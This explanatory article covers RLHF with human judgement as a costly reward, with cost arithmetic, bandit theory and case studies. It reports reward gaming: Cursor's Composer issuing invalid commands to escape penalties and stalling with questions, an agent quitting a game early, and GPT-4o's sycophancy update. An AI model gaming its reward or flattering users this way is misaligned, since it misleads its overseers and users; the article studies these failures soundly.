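# Human judgement as a costly reward signal in reinforcement learning fine-tuning, and how its cost shapes the choice of optimiser

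## What does it mean to train a model on human judgement?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People judge the system's outputs, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs of the kind they liked more likely. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT, and it has been a standard part of building chat models ever since. The algorithms come from reinforcement learning, which had many of its best-known early successes in games and simulators, where a computer can generate millions of scores. People cannot score outputs at that scale, and this limit shapes much of how RLHF works.

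### The model as a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's successive tokens gives π(y | x), the probability that the model responds to prompt x with answer y. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability. Here the policy is the model being trained, and the action is the answer it writes.

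Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a large body of text. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, the raw Llama 3.1 405B model names George W. Bush, then moves on to John McCain, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

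That further training is called fine-tuning, and it comes in two broad kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate existing answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the algorithm raises or lowers their probabilities according to a score called the reward, r(x, y). One answer sampled during training is a rollout, which many papers call an "episode" or "sample". In a video game, an episode may be a long chain of moves, but in the basic language-model setting, as Lambert explains, it is one prompt and one completed answer, with one reward for the whole answer.

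The aim is to make the expected reward as high as possible:

J = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from a set of prompts and y from π(· | x)

This is the average score the model would get if it answered prompts from that set over and over.

### Why the learning algorithm needs so many scores

There are far too many possible answers for anyone to compute that average exactly, so the policy optimiser, the algorithm that changes the policy, has to estimate from rollouts which way to go. The simplest such algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It follows the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the expected reward fastest:

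∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes answer y more probable, and the reward sets how far to move along it. The formula follows from writing J, for a given prompt, as a sum over answers of π(y | x) times r(x, y), where only π depends on the parameters. Since ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, the gradient of this sum is also an average over the model's own answers, so sampling can estimate it. The estimate requires only a number for each rollout, not a formula for the reward, so a person's verdict can serve as the reward.

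The problem is that gradient estimates are noisy. Suppose that one answer in a hundred is good and earns a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and the policy's only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of giving a good answer. The true gradient is then about 0.0099. An estimate from one rollout is 0.99 if the answer is good and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is about 0.0985, about ten times the true gradient. Averaging 100 rollouts reduces the standard deviation to about the size of the true gradient, and reducing it to a tenth of that size takes 10,000 rollouts.

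That is enough for one step. The step changes the policy, so the old rollouts no longer come from the current model. Lambert reports that practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps on a batch of rollouts before sampling new ones, and that training often runs for thousands or millions of batches.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of other answers to the same prompt, reduces noise in the gradient without changing its expected value. If every answer scores between 10 and 11, plain REINFORCE raises the probability of any answer it samples, but with a baseline of 10.5 it lowers the probability of the worse ones. A baseline would hardly matter in the one-in-a-hundred case, where the problem is that good answers are rare. PPO and GRPO, the best-known optimisers for language models, differ mainly in how they estimate a baseline and limit the size of each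 step, and both still need large numbers of scored rollouts.

### Scores from programs and scores from people

For some tasks, a program can score the model's answer. If a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, a few lines of code can check whether its final answer is 77. If it writes a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, a unit test can confirm that the tenth is 55. Lambert and colleagues named training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Once the checker exists, each additional score takes only a little computing time, so developers can go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times.

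When a model is asked to explain opportunity cost to a beginner, no unit test can check whether the explanation is clear or pitched at the right level. Much of what people want from a machine is hard to test for the same reason. The usual remedy is a hand-written formula that stands in for the real goal, but such formulas have a poor record. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects examples of agents that earned high reward without doing the task, including one that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

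So a person has to judge. At a minute per rollout, scoring the 10,000 rollouts needed for a single clean gradient step in the one-in-a-hundred example would take one person about four working weeks.

### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

People also give unreliable scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI study, found that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores when asked for an absolute number. In synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores. A comparison is a label (one recorded human judgement) that identifies the best of two or more outputs. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

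To turn noisy choices into a reward, most work uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses' scores differ by 1, the chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 95% when they differ by 3. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of 1 and 0.

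Nobody observes these hidden scores, as *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) points out, so developers train a network to estimate them. This network, the reward model, is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. This is ordinary maximum likelihood, as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) explain in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log P, where P is the probability given to the choice the person actually made. If the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the loser 1 point above the winner, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the right order.

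Giving each output a single score requires a strong assumption. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Lambert considers the formula a useful approximation that often works well in practice, but warns that measured preferences may not be consistent.

### The KL penalty

A reward model has learned from a limited set of outputs, and a policy optimiser that chases its score can take the policy far away from them. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained on a modified reward:

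R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer has become ten times as probable as it was under π₀. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so the answer's reward falls by 0.23. The average logarithm of this probability ratio over the current policy's answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

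The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a handful of answers. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, it also kept the text coherent, which mattered because they had asked labellers to judge only style. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses the penalty's most important function in RLHF generally, which is to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are still meaningful. The penalty needs no labels, since both probabilities come from the models themselves.

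### Labels, reward model, policy optimisation

These parts fit together in a pipeline of three stages, which usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning:

1. People label a set of the model's outputs.
2. Developers train a reward model on the labels.
3. A policy optimiser improves the policy against the reward model's score, minus the KL penalty.

For one task, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a cheerful tone. The model generated four continuations of each excerpt, and labellers working through Scale AI picked the best, for a total of 5,000 comparisons. The reward model started as a copy of the language model and was trained on the labels in a single pass. PPO then ran for 2 million rollouts, all scored by the reward model rather than by people. In the final evaluation, people preferred the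 fine-tuned model's text to the original's 88% of the time. On a second task, vivid physical description, they preferred it 86% of the time.

InstructGPT followed the same plan on a larger scale. By Lambert's account, it used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Recent recipes use many more rounds and add verifiable rewards, but they keep this division of labour. Kaufmann and colleagues describe its advantage as a form of semi-supervised learning, in which labelled rollouts train the reward model and unlabelled ones continue to improve the policy.

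### Two kinds of efficiency

Reinforcement learning theorists traditionally judge algorithms by how many samples they need. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use sample complexity, the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below some threshold. This single count is enough when every sample comes with a reward. In the three-stage pipeline, humans never see most of the samples, so human labels and samples have to be counted separately. Label efficiency is how much the policy improves per human label, and rollout efficiency is how much it improves per output sampled and scored, whoever or whatever does the scoring.

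Ziegler and colleagues' cheerful-text run used 400 rollouts for every comparison. They also tested directly how many labels a reward model saves, using a classifier of Amazon reviews in place of the human. One policy trained on the classifier's own score for every rollout. Others trained on a reward model that had learned from a limited number of the classifier's choices, and with 20,000 to 60,000 choices they did nearly as well. The reward model greatly reduced the number of judgements needed, but it was not a way to reduce the number of rollouts. The classifier never contradicted itself, so the method probably did better in this test than it would with human labellers.

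A method can be label-efficient without being rollout-efficient, and vice versa. Suppose two teams train the same model to the same quality. Team A collects 5,000 labels, trains a reward model on them and runs 2 million rollouts against it. Team B has a person score every rollout and needs 50,000 rollouts, so it also needs 50,000 labels. Team A uses a tenth as many labels as Team B but forty times as many rollouts. If Team A switched to an optimiser that needed half as many rollouts, it would run 1 million fewer but still need all 5,000 labels.

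Team A spends less than the other team if a label costs more than about 43 times as much as a rollout, because it needs 45,000 fewer labels but 1.95 million more rollouts. This comparison leaves out the cost of the reward model itself.

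## What does a human judgement cost, and how many are worth buying?

The price of a label depends mostly on how long the judgement takes and what the person judging earns. Simple judgements are cheap. For *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace $0.10 to judge a short text and $0.20 to judge a film review. They chose these rates to ensure that everyone earned at least $15 an hour, which allows at most 24 seconds for a short text and 48 for a review. Five workers judged each text, so the total was $0.50 for a short text and $1 for a review.

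Conversations with a chatbot take longer. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated their price from a 2022 project in which Ganguli and colleagues spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers. That comes to $1.54 per sample for the roughly 39,000 samples in Ganguli and colleagues' paper, or $1.33 for the roughly 45,000 in the public release. Banerjee and colleagues chose a deliberately low figure of $1.30, which pays for just over five minutes of work at $15 an hour.

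The estimate is rough. The samples were red-team conversations, in which workers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, and each probably took longer than picking the better of two answers. But the figure covers only the workers' pay, not the cost of recruiting and managing them.

Pay also varies, from about $1 to $50 an hour across all kinds of annotation work, according to 2023 estimates cited in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025). If someone earning $50 an hour needs half an hour to check a proof or a legal argument, the label costs $25, about 19 times Banerjee and colleagues' figure.

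### Contracts and waiting

Developers who want labels in bulk often go to a data company such as Scale AI. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, gives the example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The developer and the vendor use the first weeks to sort out the instructions, and the developer can expect to discard more data from those weeks than from later ones. The developer hopes that the labels will be visibly improving the model by week four or five.

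At $1.30 each, $500,000 would pay for about 385,000 judgements. A real contract of that size would buy fewer, because the money must also cover the vendor's staff and profit. A developer that throws out a third of its judgements also pays 50% more for each one it keeps.

Developers cannot always get labels quickly, even when they can pay for them. According to Lambert, vendors are short of workers and favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, and developers have to book work on mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Labels are most useful when they concern outputs from the current model or a closely related one, so they may go stale if they arrive before the developer's training pipeline is ready. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never contributes to a final model.

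### Disagreement between raters

A label is also worth less if another person would have given a different one. For the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed among themselves 77% of the time.

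Ziegler and colleagues found much lower agreement, but their labellers were choosing the best of four texts. People answering at random agree 50% of the time when there are two options and 25% when there are four. To make the comparison fairer, the table divides agreement above chance by its maximum possible value, so that 0 means random answers and 1 means perfect agreement. It treats the InstructGPT figures as agreement on pairs.

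| Raters | Options | Agreement | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labellers | 2 | 73% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, second group | 2 | 77% | 0.55 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, labellers, cheerful text | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, labellers, Reddit summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, the researchers, cheerful text | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, two of the researchers, helpfulness | 2 | 80% | 0.60 |
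| Banerjee and colleagues, the same two, summaries | 2 | 60% | 0.20 |

(The main text of Ziegler and colleagues' paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labellers. The more detailed table in its appendix assigns those figures to pairs of labellers.)

After the adjustment, Ziegler and colleagues' researchers agreed about as well as InstructGPT's labellers, while their paid labellers agreed much less. Agreement depends on the task as well as the people. Banerjee and colleagues' two raters agreed well on which answer was more helpful and poorly on which summary was better, though they rated only 50 pairs of each kind.

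The rate at which raters agree can be used to estimate roughly how many labels are wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each rater independently finds it with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so agreement of 73% implies that q is about 0.84 and roughly one label in six is wrong. Asking three people and taking the majority raises accuracy to about 93%, at three times the price. If raters disagree because their tastes differ, there is no right answer, so a majority vote can't make the label more accurate.

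Disagreement also makes careless workers harder to spot, since an honest rater may give an unusual answer too. To catch them in Ziegler and colleagues' project, Scale AI mixed in questions on which several trusted labellers had already agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Those answers cost money but never reached the reward model. The researchers warn that in a short training run this overhead can easily exceed the cost of the labels they use, although in their longer runs it was modest. They also gave 5% of the questions to five people each to measure agreement, so 60,000 labels cover only about 50,000 different questions.

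### Paying people to score every rollout

Ziegler and colleagues ran PPO for 2 million rollouts and used at most 60,000 labels. The table applies three prices to both numbers.

| Price per judgement | 2 million rollouts | 60,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (a short text in TCAB) | $200,000 | $6,000 |
| $1.30 (Banerjee and colleagues' estimate) | $2.6 million | $78,000 |
| $25 (half an hour at $50 an hour) | $50 million | $1.5 million |

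These sums are based on later or hypothetical prices for an older run, and on a choice among four texts costing the same as a score for one, so they are not what OpenAI paid, or would have paid, in 2019. The ratio of 33 to 1 is the same at any price. The 5,000 labels for the cheerful-text task would have cost $6,500 at the middle price.

Time is as big an obstacle as money. If each judgement took one minute, a team of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, would need about 21 working weeks to score 2 million rollouts. The same team could produce 60,000 labels with 25 hours of work per person. The optimiser would also be idle for most of those 21 weeks, because it needs the scores from one batch before it can generate the next.

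The summarisation runs used batches of 512, so two million rollouts came to about 3,900 batches, near the low end of the thousands to millions that Lambert gives for reinforcement learning today. A run of 100,000 batches of that size would have 51 million rollouts, and human scores for all of them would cost $67 million at $1.30 each.

### A model of paying to see the reward

None of this settles whether 60,000 labels was the right number to buy. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question in a much simpler setting, a variant of the multi-armed bandit. In each of n rounds, a learner chooses one of K options. Each option has a fixed average reward that the learner does not know. The learner receives the reward whether or not it looks at it, but each look subtracts c from the learner's total. The aim is to minimise regret, which here means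 the reward lost by not always choosing the best option, plus everything subtracted for looking.

The best plan is to buy all the judgements first. A learner that doesn't buy one in a given round has learned nothing by the next, and has one round fewer in which to use what a judgement might teach it. If a judgement wasn't worth its price before, it cannot be worth it now. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) gives a full proof, showing that the expected regret of any strategy does not rise if all its paid rounds are moved to the beginning and one of its unpaid choices, picked at random, is then repeated until the end.

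So the learner only has to decide how long to keep observing rewards. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that each observation costs at least 1, and that the learner observes each option's reward m times before committing to the option with the highest average reward.

1. The looks cost cKm. The learner also loses some reward by trying bad options, but never more than 1 per look, so this at most doubles the cost.
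2. After m looks, the error in each option's average is about 1/√m. The learner may therefore commit to an option that is worse than the best by about that much. Over n rounds, the mistake costs about n/√m.
3. The total is about cKm + n/√m. More looking raises the first term and lowers the second.
4. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives cK = n / (2m^(3/2)), so m = (n / 2cK)^(2/3).
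5. Putting this value back into the total gives about 1.9 × (cK)^(1/3) × n^(2/3). A third of that is the cost of looking and two thirds is the cost of mistakes.

The derivation ignores constants and a logarithmic factor for comparing many options at once, so it shows how the quantities scale, not exact amounts.

Suppose a company has ten versions of a chatbot and expects the one it chooses to answer a billion questions. The best possible answer is worth one cent more to the company than the worst possible one. A human judgement costs $1.30, so c is 130 in units of reward. The formula gives m ≈ 5,300 judgements per version, or about 53,000 in all, which cost $69,000. The expected cost of choosing a slightly inferior version is about $138,000.

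If a judgement cost eight times as much, $10.40, the company should buy only a quarter as many, about 13,000. Its spending on judgements would still double, and so would the cost of mistakes. If the price stayed at $1.30 but the number of questions rose eightfold, the company should buy four times as many judgements. A developer should therefore buy more judgements for a model that many people will use for a long time than for one it will replace next month.

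### How the result compares with the published theory

Krueger and colleagues give the n^(2/3) rate and the plan of observing rewards first, but not the factor (cK)^(1/3). Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (2023), proved that any algorithm's worst-case regret is at least proportional to c^(1/3) n^(2/3). They also showed that many ordinary bandit algorithms can be adapted to costly rewards by running them with a fixed number of paid observations, then continuing without any more. The best number of observations falls as c^(−2/3), as in the derivation above.

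The dependence on K was harder to establish. Seldin and colleagues had already found nearly the same expression, with an extra logarithm, in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014), but in their setting an adversary could choose the rewards and the learner could pay to see options it had not chosen. For the setting here, the guarantee for one of Tucker and colleagues' algorithms grew in proportion to K. Schur and colleagues reduced this to K^(1/3) and proved that this rate cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors when the options are unrelated and all cost the same to observe.

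When judgements are free, the best achievable regret grows only as √(Kn). In the chatbot example that is on the order of $1,000, compared with about $206,000 when each judgement costs $1.30. The difference comes from options that are nearly equal. A learner needs about 1/Δ² judgements to tell apart two options whose averages differ by Δ. If judgements are free, it loses only Δ each time it tries the worse option, so it loses little by comparing close options. If each judgement costs c, the comparison costs about c/Δ², while choosing the wrong option costs at most nΔ. These costs are equal when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), and guessing is cheaper when the difference is smaller. In the chatbot example this threshold is about 0.5% of the reward scale.

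In practice, a learner does not know in advance how much the options differ, so it has to decide when to stop as it goes along. Krueger and colleagues explain that valuing observations one at a time makes the learner stop too soon, because a single extra observation rarely changes which option seems best and so seems worthless. They propose estimating how many observations it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the leader, and continuing only if that many would cost less than some multiple of the expected loss from committing now. When Tucker and colleagues tested this rule against their own methods, it stopped earlier but was much more likely to settle on the wrong option. It did comparatively well when the options were close or when few rounds remained in which a mistake would matter.

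### From ten options to a language model

A language model has far more than ten options. If every possible answer were a separate option with its own unknown reward, K would be too large for any budget. But answers resemble one another, so a judgement of one is evidence about others. Schur and colleagues extended the theory to related options whose prices can differ. In one of their simulations, their main algorithm's regret hardly rose as one option became more expensive to observe, because the algorithm could estimate that option's value from similar, cheaper ones. A reward model relies on the same kind of resemblance when it scores answers that nobody has judged.

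The advice to look first and then stop for good applies less well to fine-tuning, because it assumes that the options stay the same. A policy in training starts to produce answers unlike any that people have judged, so developers have a reason to buy more labels later, even at the same price.

The formula also assumes that the first looks are the most valuable, which is not always true of fine-tuning labels. Banerjee and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on different numbers of human comparisons of Reddit summaries, then had another language model compare its summaries with reference ones. Without this training, Qwen's summaries won 41% of the time. After training on 230 comparisons, which cost $300 at $1.30 each, they won only 20%. The model needed about 6,000 comparisons, or $7,800, to get back to where it had started, and reached 53% with 12,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest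 that a small training set can damage a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. Two other models, Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had almost no summarising ability to lose. They barely improved with up to $1,000 of human comparisons, but improved sharply with $13,000.

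## Can people's scores be fed straight to the learning algorithm?

In principle, people's scores can be fed straight to the learning algorithm. REINFORCE needs only a numerical reward for each rollout, which a person can supply. This setup has no reward model whose mistakes the policy could exploit.

A person's score applies only to the answer they read, so it soon becomes useless for training. PPO can reuse a batch of scored answers for a few steps by reweighting them according to how their probabilities have changed, but then it needs new answers, which people also have to score.

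Human error also makes the gradient noisier. Suppose the person in the one-in-a-hundred example gets 16% of the labels wrong, as the agreement among InstructGPT's labellers implied. The expected gradient then shrinks by about a third, and the optimiser needs about 18,000 labels instead of 10,000 before it can take a clean step.

### Live feedback: TAMER and COACH

Early interactive systems shortened the wait for feedback by having a person watch the learner and react immediately. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) describes one in which a person scores the learner's actions, a model learns to predict the scores, and the learner takes the action with the highest predicted score. In Tetris, it was clearing more than 50 lines a game by its third game, and it learned about ten times faster than the best programs without a human trainer. Although the person gives the scores live, they reach the learner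 only through this reward model.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) does use the feedback directly. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues designed it after an experiment on how people give feedback (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017). They asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest permitted route. The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour so that every dog took the same mediocre route in the third and final round. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had taken the same route before, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route.

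The workers were judging the step against what they had come to expect from the dog. This resembles a quantity that reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation. COACH therefore treats the feedback f as an estimate of the advantage. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to deep networks, the gradient for action a in situation s is

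∇J = E[ f · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

This is REINFORCE with the trainer's feedback f in place of the reward r. In effect, the trainer has already subtracted the baseline. But such feedback goes out of date quickly, because a trainer who praises an action while the policy is poor may criticise the same action once the policy has improved.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. People can't score actions at that speed, and they typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. COACH therefore credited each button press to the decision six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the decisions before that, so one press could apply to dozens of decisions. The robot learned each of five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes.

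With the same trainer, TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, many rapid rewards had taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball. One more reward then lowered TAMER's estimate of how good staying still was, and the robot drove off. COACH avoids this because any positive feedback makes an action more likely. But the trainer was one of the researchers, so the test is weak evidence of how either method would work with ordinary users.

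Both methods also leave the hardest part to the person, who must judge each action by its long-term consequences. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) includes the objection that this limits the learner's ingenuity. The trainer doesn't have to be good at the task, though. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) reports that a later version of TAMER, which used a deep network, outperformed its trainers.

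### Stored ratings of translations

Live training needs a person to give ratings throughout the run, so a company might prefer to learn from ratings it already has. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried this at eBay in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*. eBay users had given 148,000 star ratings to Spanish translations of 69,412 product titles. The researchers used these ratings as rewards and measured the results with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.

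The ratings didn't help. BLEU was 28.4 before training and 28.2 after it, whether the researchers used the real ratings or randomised them. Users' average ratings did not correlate with those of three bilingual experts, although the experts also agreed poorly with one another. Users may have been rating the product, its photograph or their shopping experience. When the researchers instead trained the model to reproduce the logged translations, whatever their ratings, BLEU rose to 34.5. Training on only the five-star translations did no better.

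eBay's search logs were more useful. If someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, any words that the title shared with the query were probably well translated. Rewarding those words raised a measure of the match between titles and queries from 63 to 68. BLEU hardly changed, rising from 34.4 to 34.5.

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) studied what more reliable ratings could do. They collected judgements of 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks. Sixteen university students rated the translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Another 14 saw the same translations as 400 pairs and chose the better of each pair, or neither.

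The two kinds of judgement were about equally reliable. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, raters scored 0.23 on the five-point scale and 0.24 on pairs. Because some people rate more harshly than others, adjusting for each person's average and spread raised the five-point figure to 0.28. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised it to 0.51. The best figure for pairs was 0.39, with five raters. When the same item came up twice, people were somewhat more consistent with themselves on pairs (0.51 against 0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant.

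The researchers then compared two ways of using the judgements. In the first, they trained the translation model directly on the 800 stored scores, making highly rated translations more probable. In the second, they trained a reward estimator, a small reward model that scored new translations during reinforcement learning. They repeated both with simulated scores, which were computed from reference translations and so had no human inconsistency. The table gives the BLEU scores.

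| Training signal | Human judgements | Simulated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| 800 stored scores, used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Estimator trained on pairs | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Estimator trained on ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Direct score for every new translation | not tested | 32.5 |

Direct training gained half a point and the better estimator gained 1.1. Replacing the human scores with consistent simulated ones made almost no difference, so the main limit on direct training was probably the number of scored translations. The last row supports this, because direct training gained 5.5 points when every new translation received a score. Only a program could supply that many scores.

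The researchers also trained the estimator on about 90,000 translations of other texts, scored by a program. These made up most of its training examples, so the result doesn't show how well the estimator would work with only the 800 human ratings. The direct method's result also doesn't show how well live human scoring could work, because the students never saw translations from the model in training.

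The advantage of ratings over pairs is surprising because Ziegler and colleagues had found absolute scores hard to collect. One reason may be that raters can use the scale to mark both translations as bad, which they can't do when choosing between them. The same 800 translations also produced twice as many ratings as choices.

### Image models and single prompts

Direct human judgement has worked with far fewer labels when the task is narrow. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) introduced D3PO, a method for image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. People marked the deformed images in five rounds of 1,000 images, all generated from the prompt "1 hand". D3PO turns such labels into comparisons and makes each of the 20 steps that led to the better image more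 probable, so one comparison supplies 20 training examples.

*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) got a similar result with fewer labels. The original model drew a normal hand 12% of the time. D3PO raised this to 33% with 5,000 labels, while HERO reached 34% with 1,152. In each round of HERO, a person marks images as good or bad and picks the best one. A small network trained on these labels measures how similar each image is to the best one, and that similarity is the image's reward. HERO therefore learns a reward too, though only from the current task's labels.

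Hiranaka and colleagues also tested a version without the learned reward, in which a good image earned 1 and a bad one 0. The prompt asked for a narcissus by a spring with its reflection in the water. The original model succeeded about 40% of the time, the version with raw human labels 78%, and the full method 91%. Each trained version used 512 labels, which would cost about $51 at ten cents each.

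Such a small number can be enough partly because the original model already succeeded often. At a success rate of 40%, a clean gradient step needs only 150 rollouts, by the same calculation that gave 10,000 in the one-in-a-hundred example.

The 78% is also partly due to a second technique. HERO generates new images from noise close to the noise that produced good ones, and it continues to do so after training, so some of the improvement comes from the starting noise rather than the model. For most tasks, the people who supplied the labels also judged the final images. That is reasonable for a model meant to suit one person's taste, but it is weaker evidence that others would like the results.

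Some of what the model learned carried over to related prompts. But *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that, in general, a reward model can be applied to new prompts and reused in later training runs, while D3PO needs preference data for each.

### Training on what users do

A product with enough users can collect judgements without paying for them. The company Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion or carries on typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company uses these reactions as rewards in a policy-gradient algorithm.

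In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's length and other factors.

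Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. If only a tenth of the requests in two hours led to a suggestion, buying that many judgements at ten cents each would cost $330,000 per step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

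In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reported that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a test on users, edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. Even with a lot of data, the signal was noisy enough to require large batches.

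Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Composer could still game the reward without a reward model, because Cursor's engineers had to write rules for turning user behaviour into a number.

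### Cheap signals and biased ones

Users sometimes prefer worse answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and notes that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

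OpenAI didn't specify how it turned the clicks into a reward. Its training scores newly written answers that no user has seen, so it probably used a model that predicted the clicks. The bias was in the clicks, so it would also have affected training directly on them. Collecting more clicks averages out random mistakes, but not a preference that most users share, such as a liking for flattery.

The usual checks missed the problem. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users with good results, but it judged those trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI still considers the clicks useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky: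 "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong."

### When direct use makes sense

Suppose direct training needs N labels, while a reward model needs only n labels but costs F to build and run. If each label costs c, direct training is cheaper when

c × (N − n) < F

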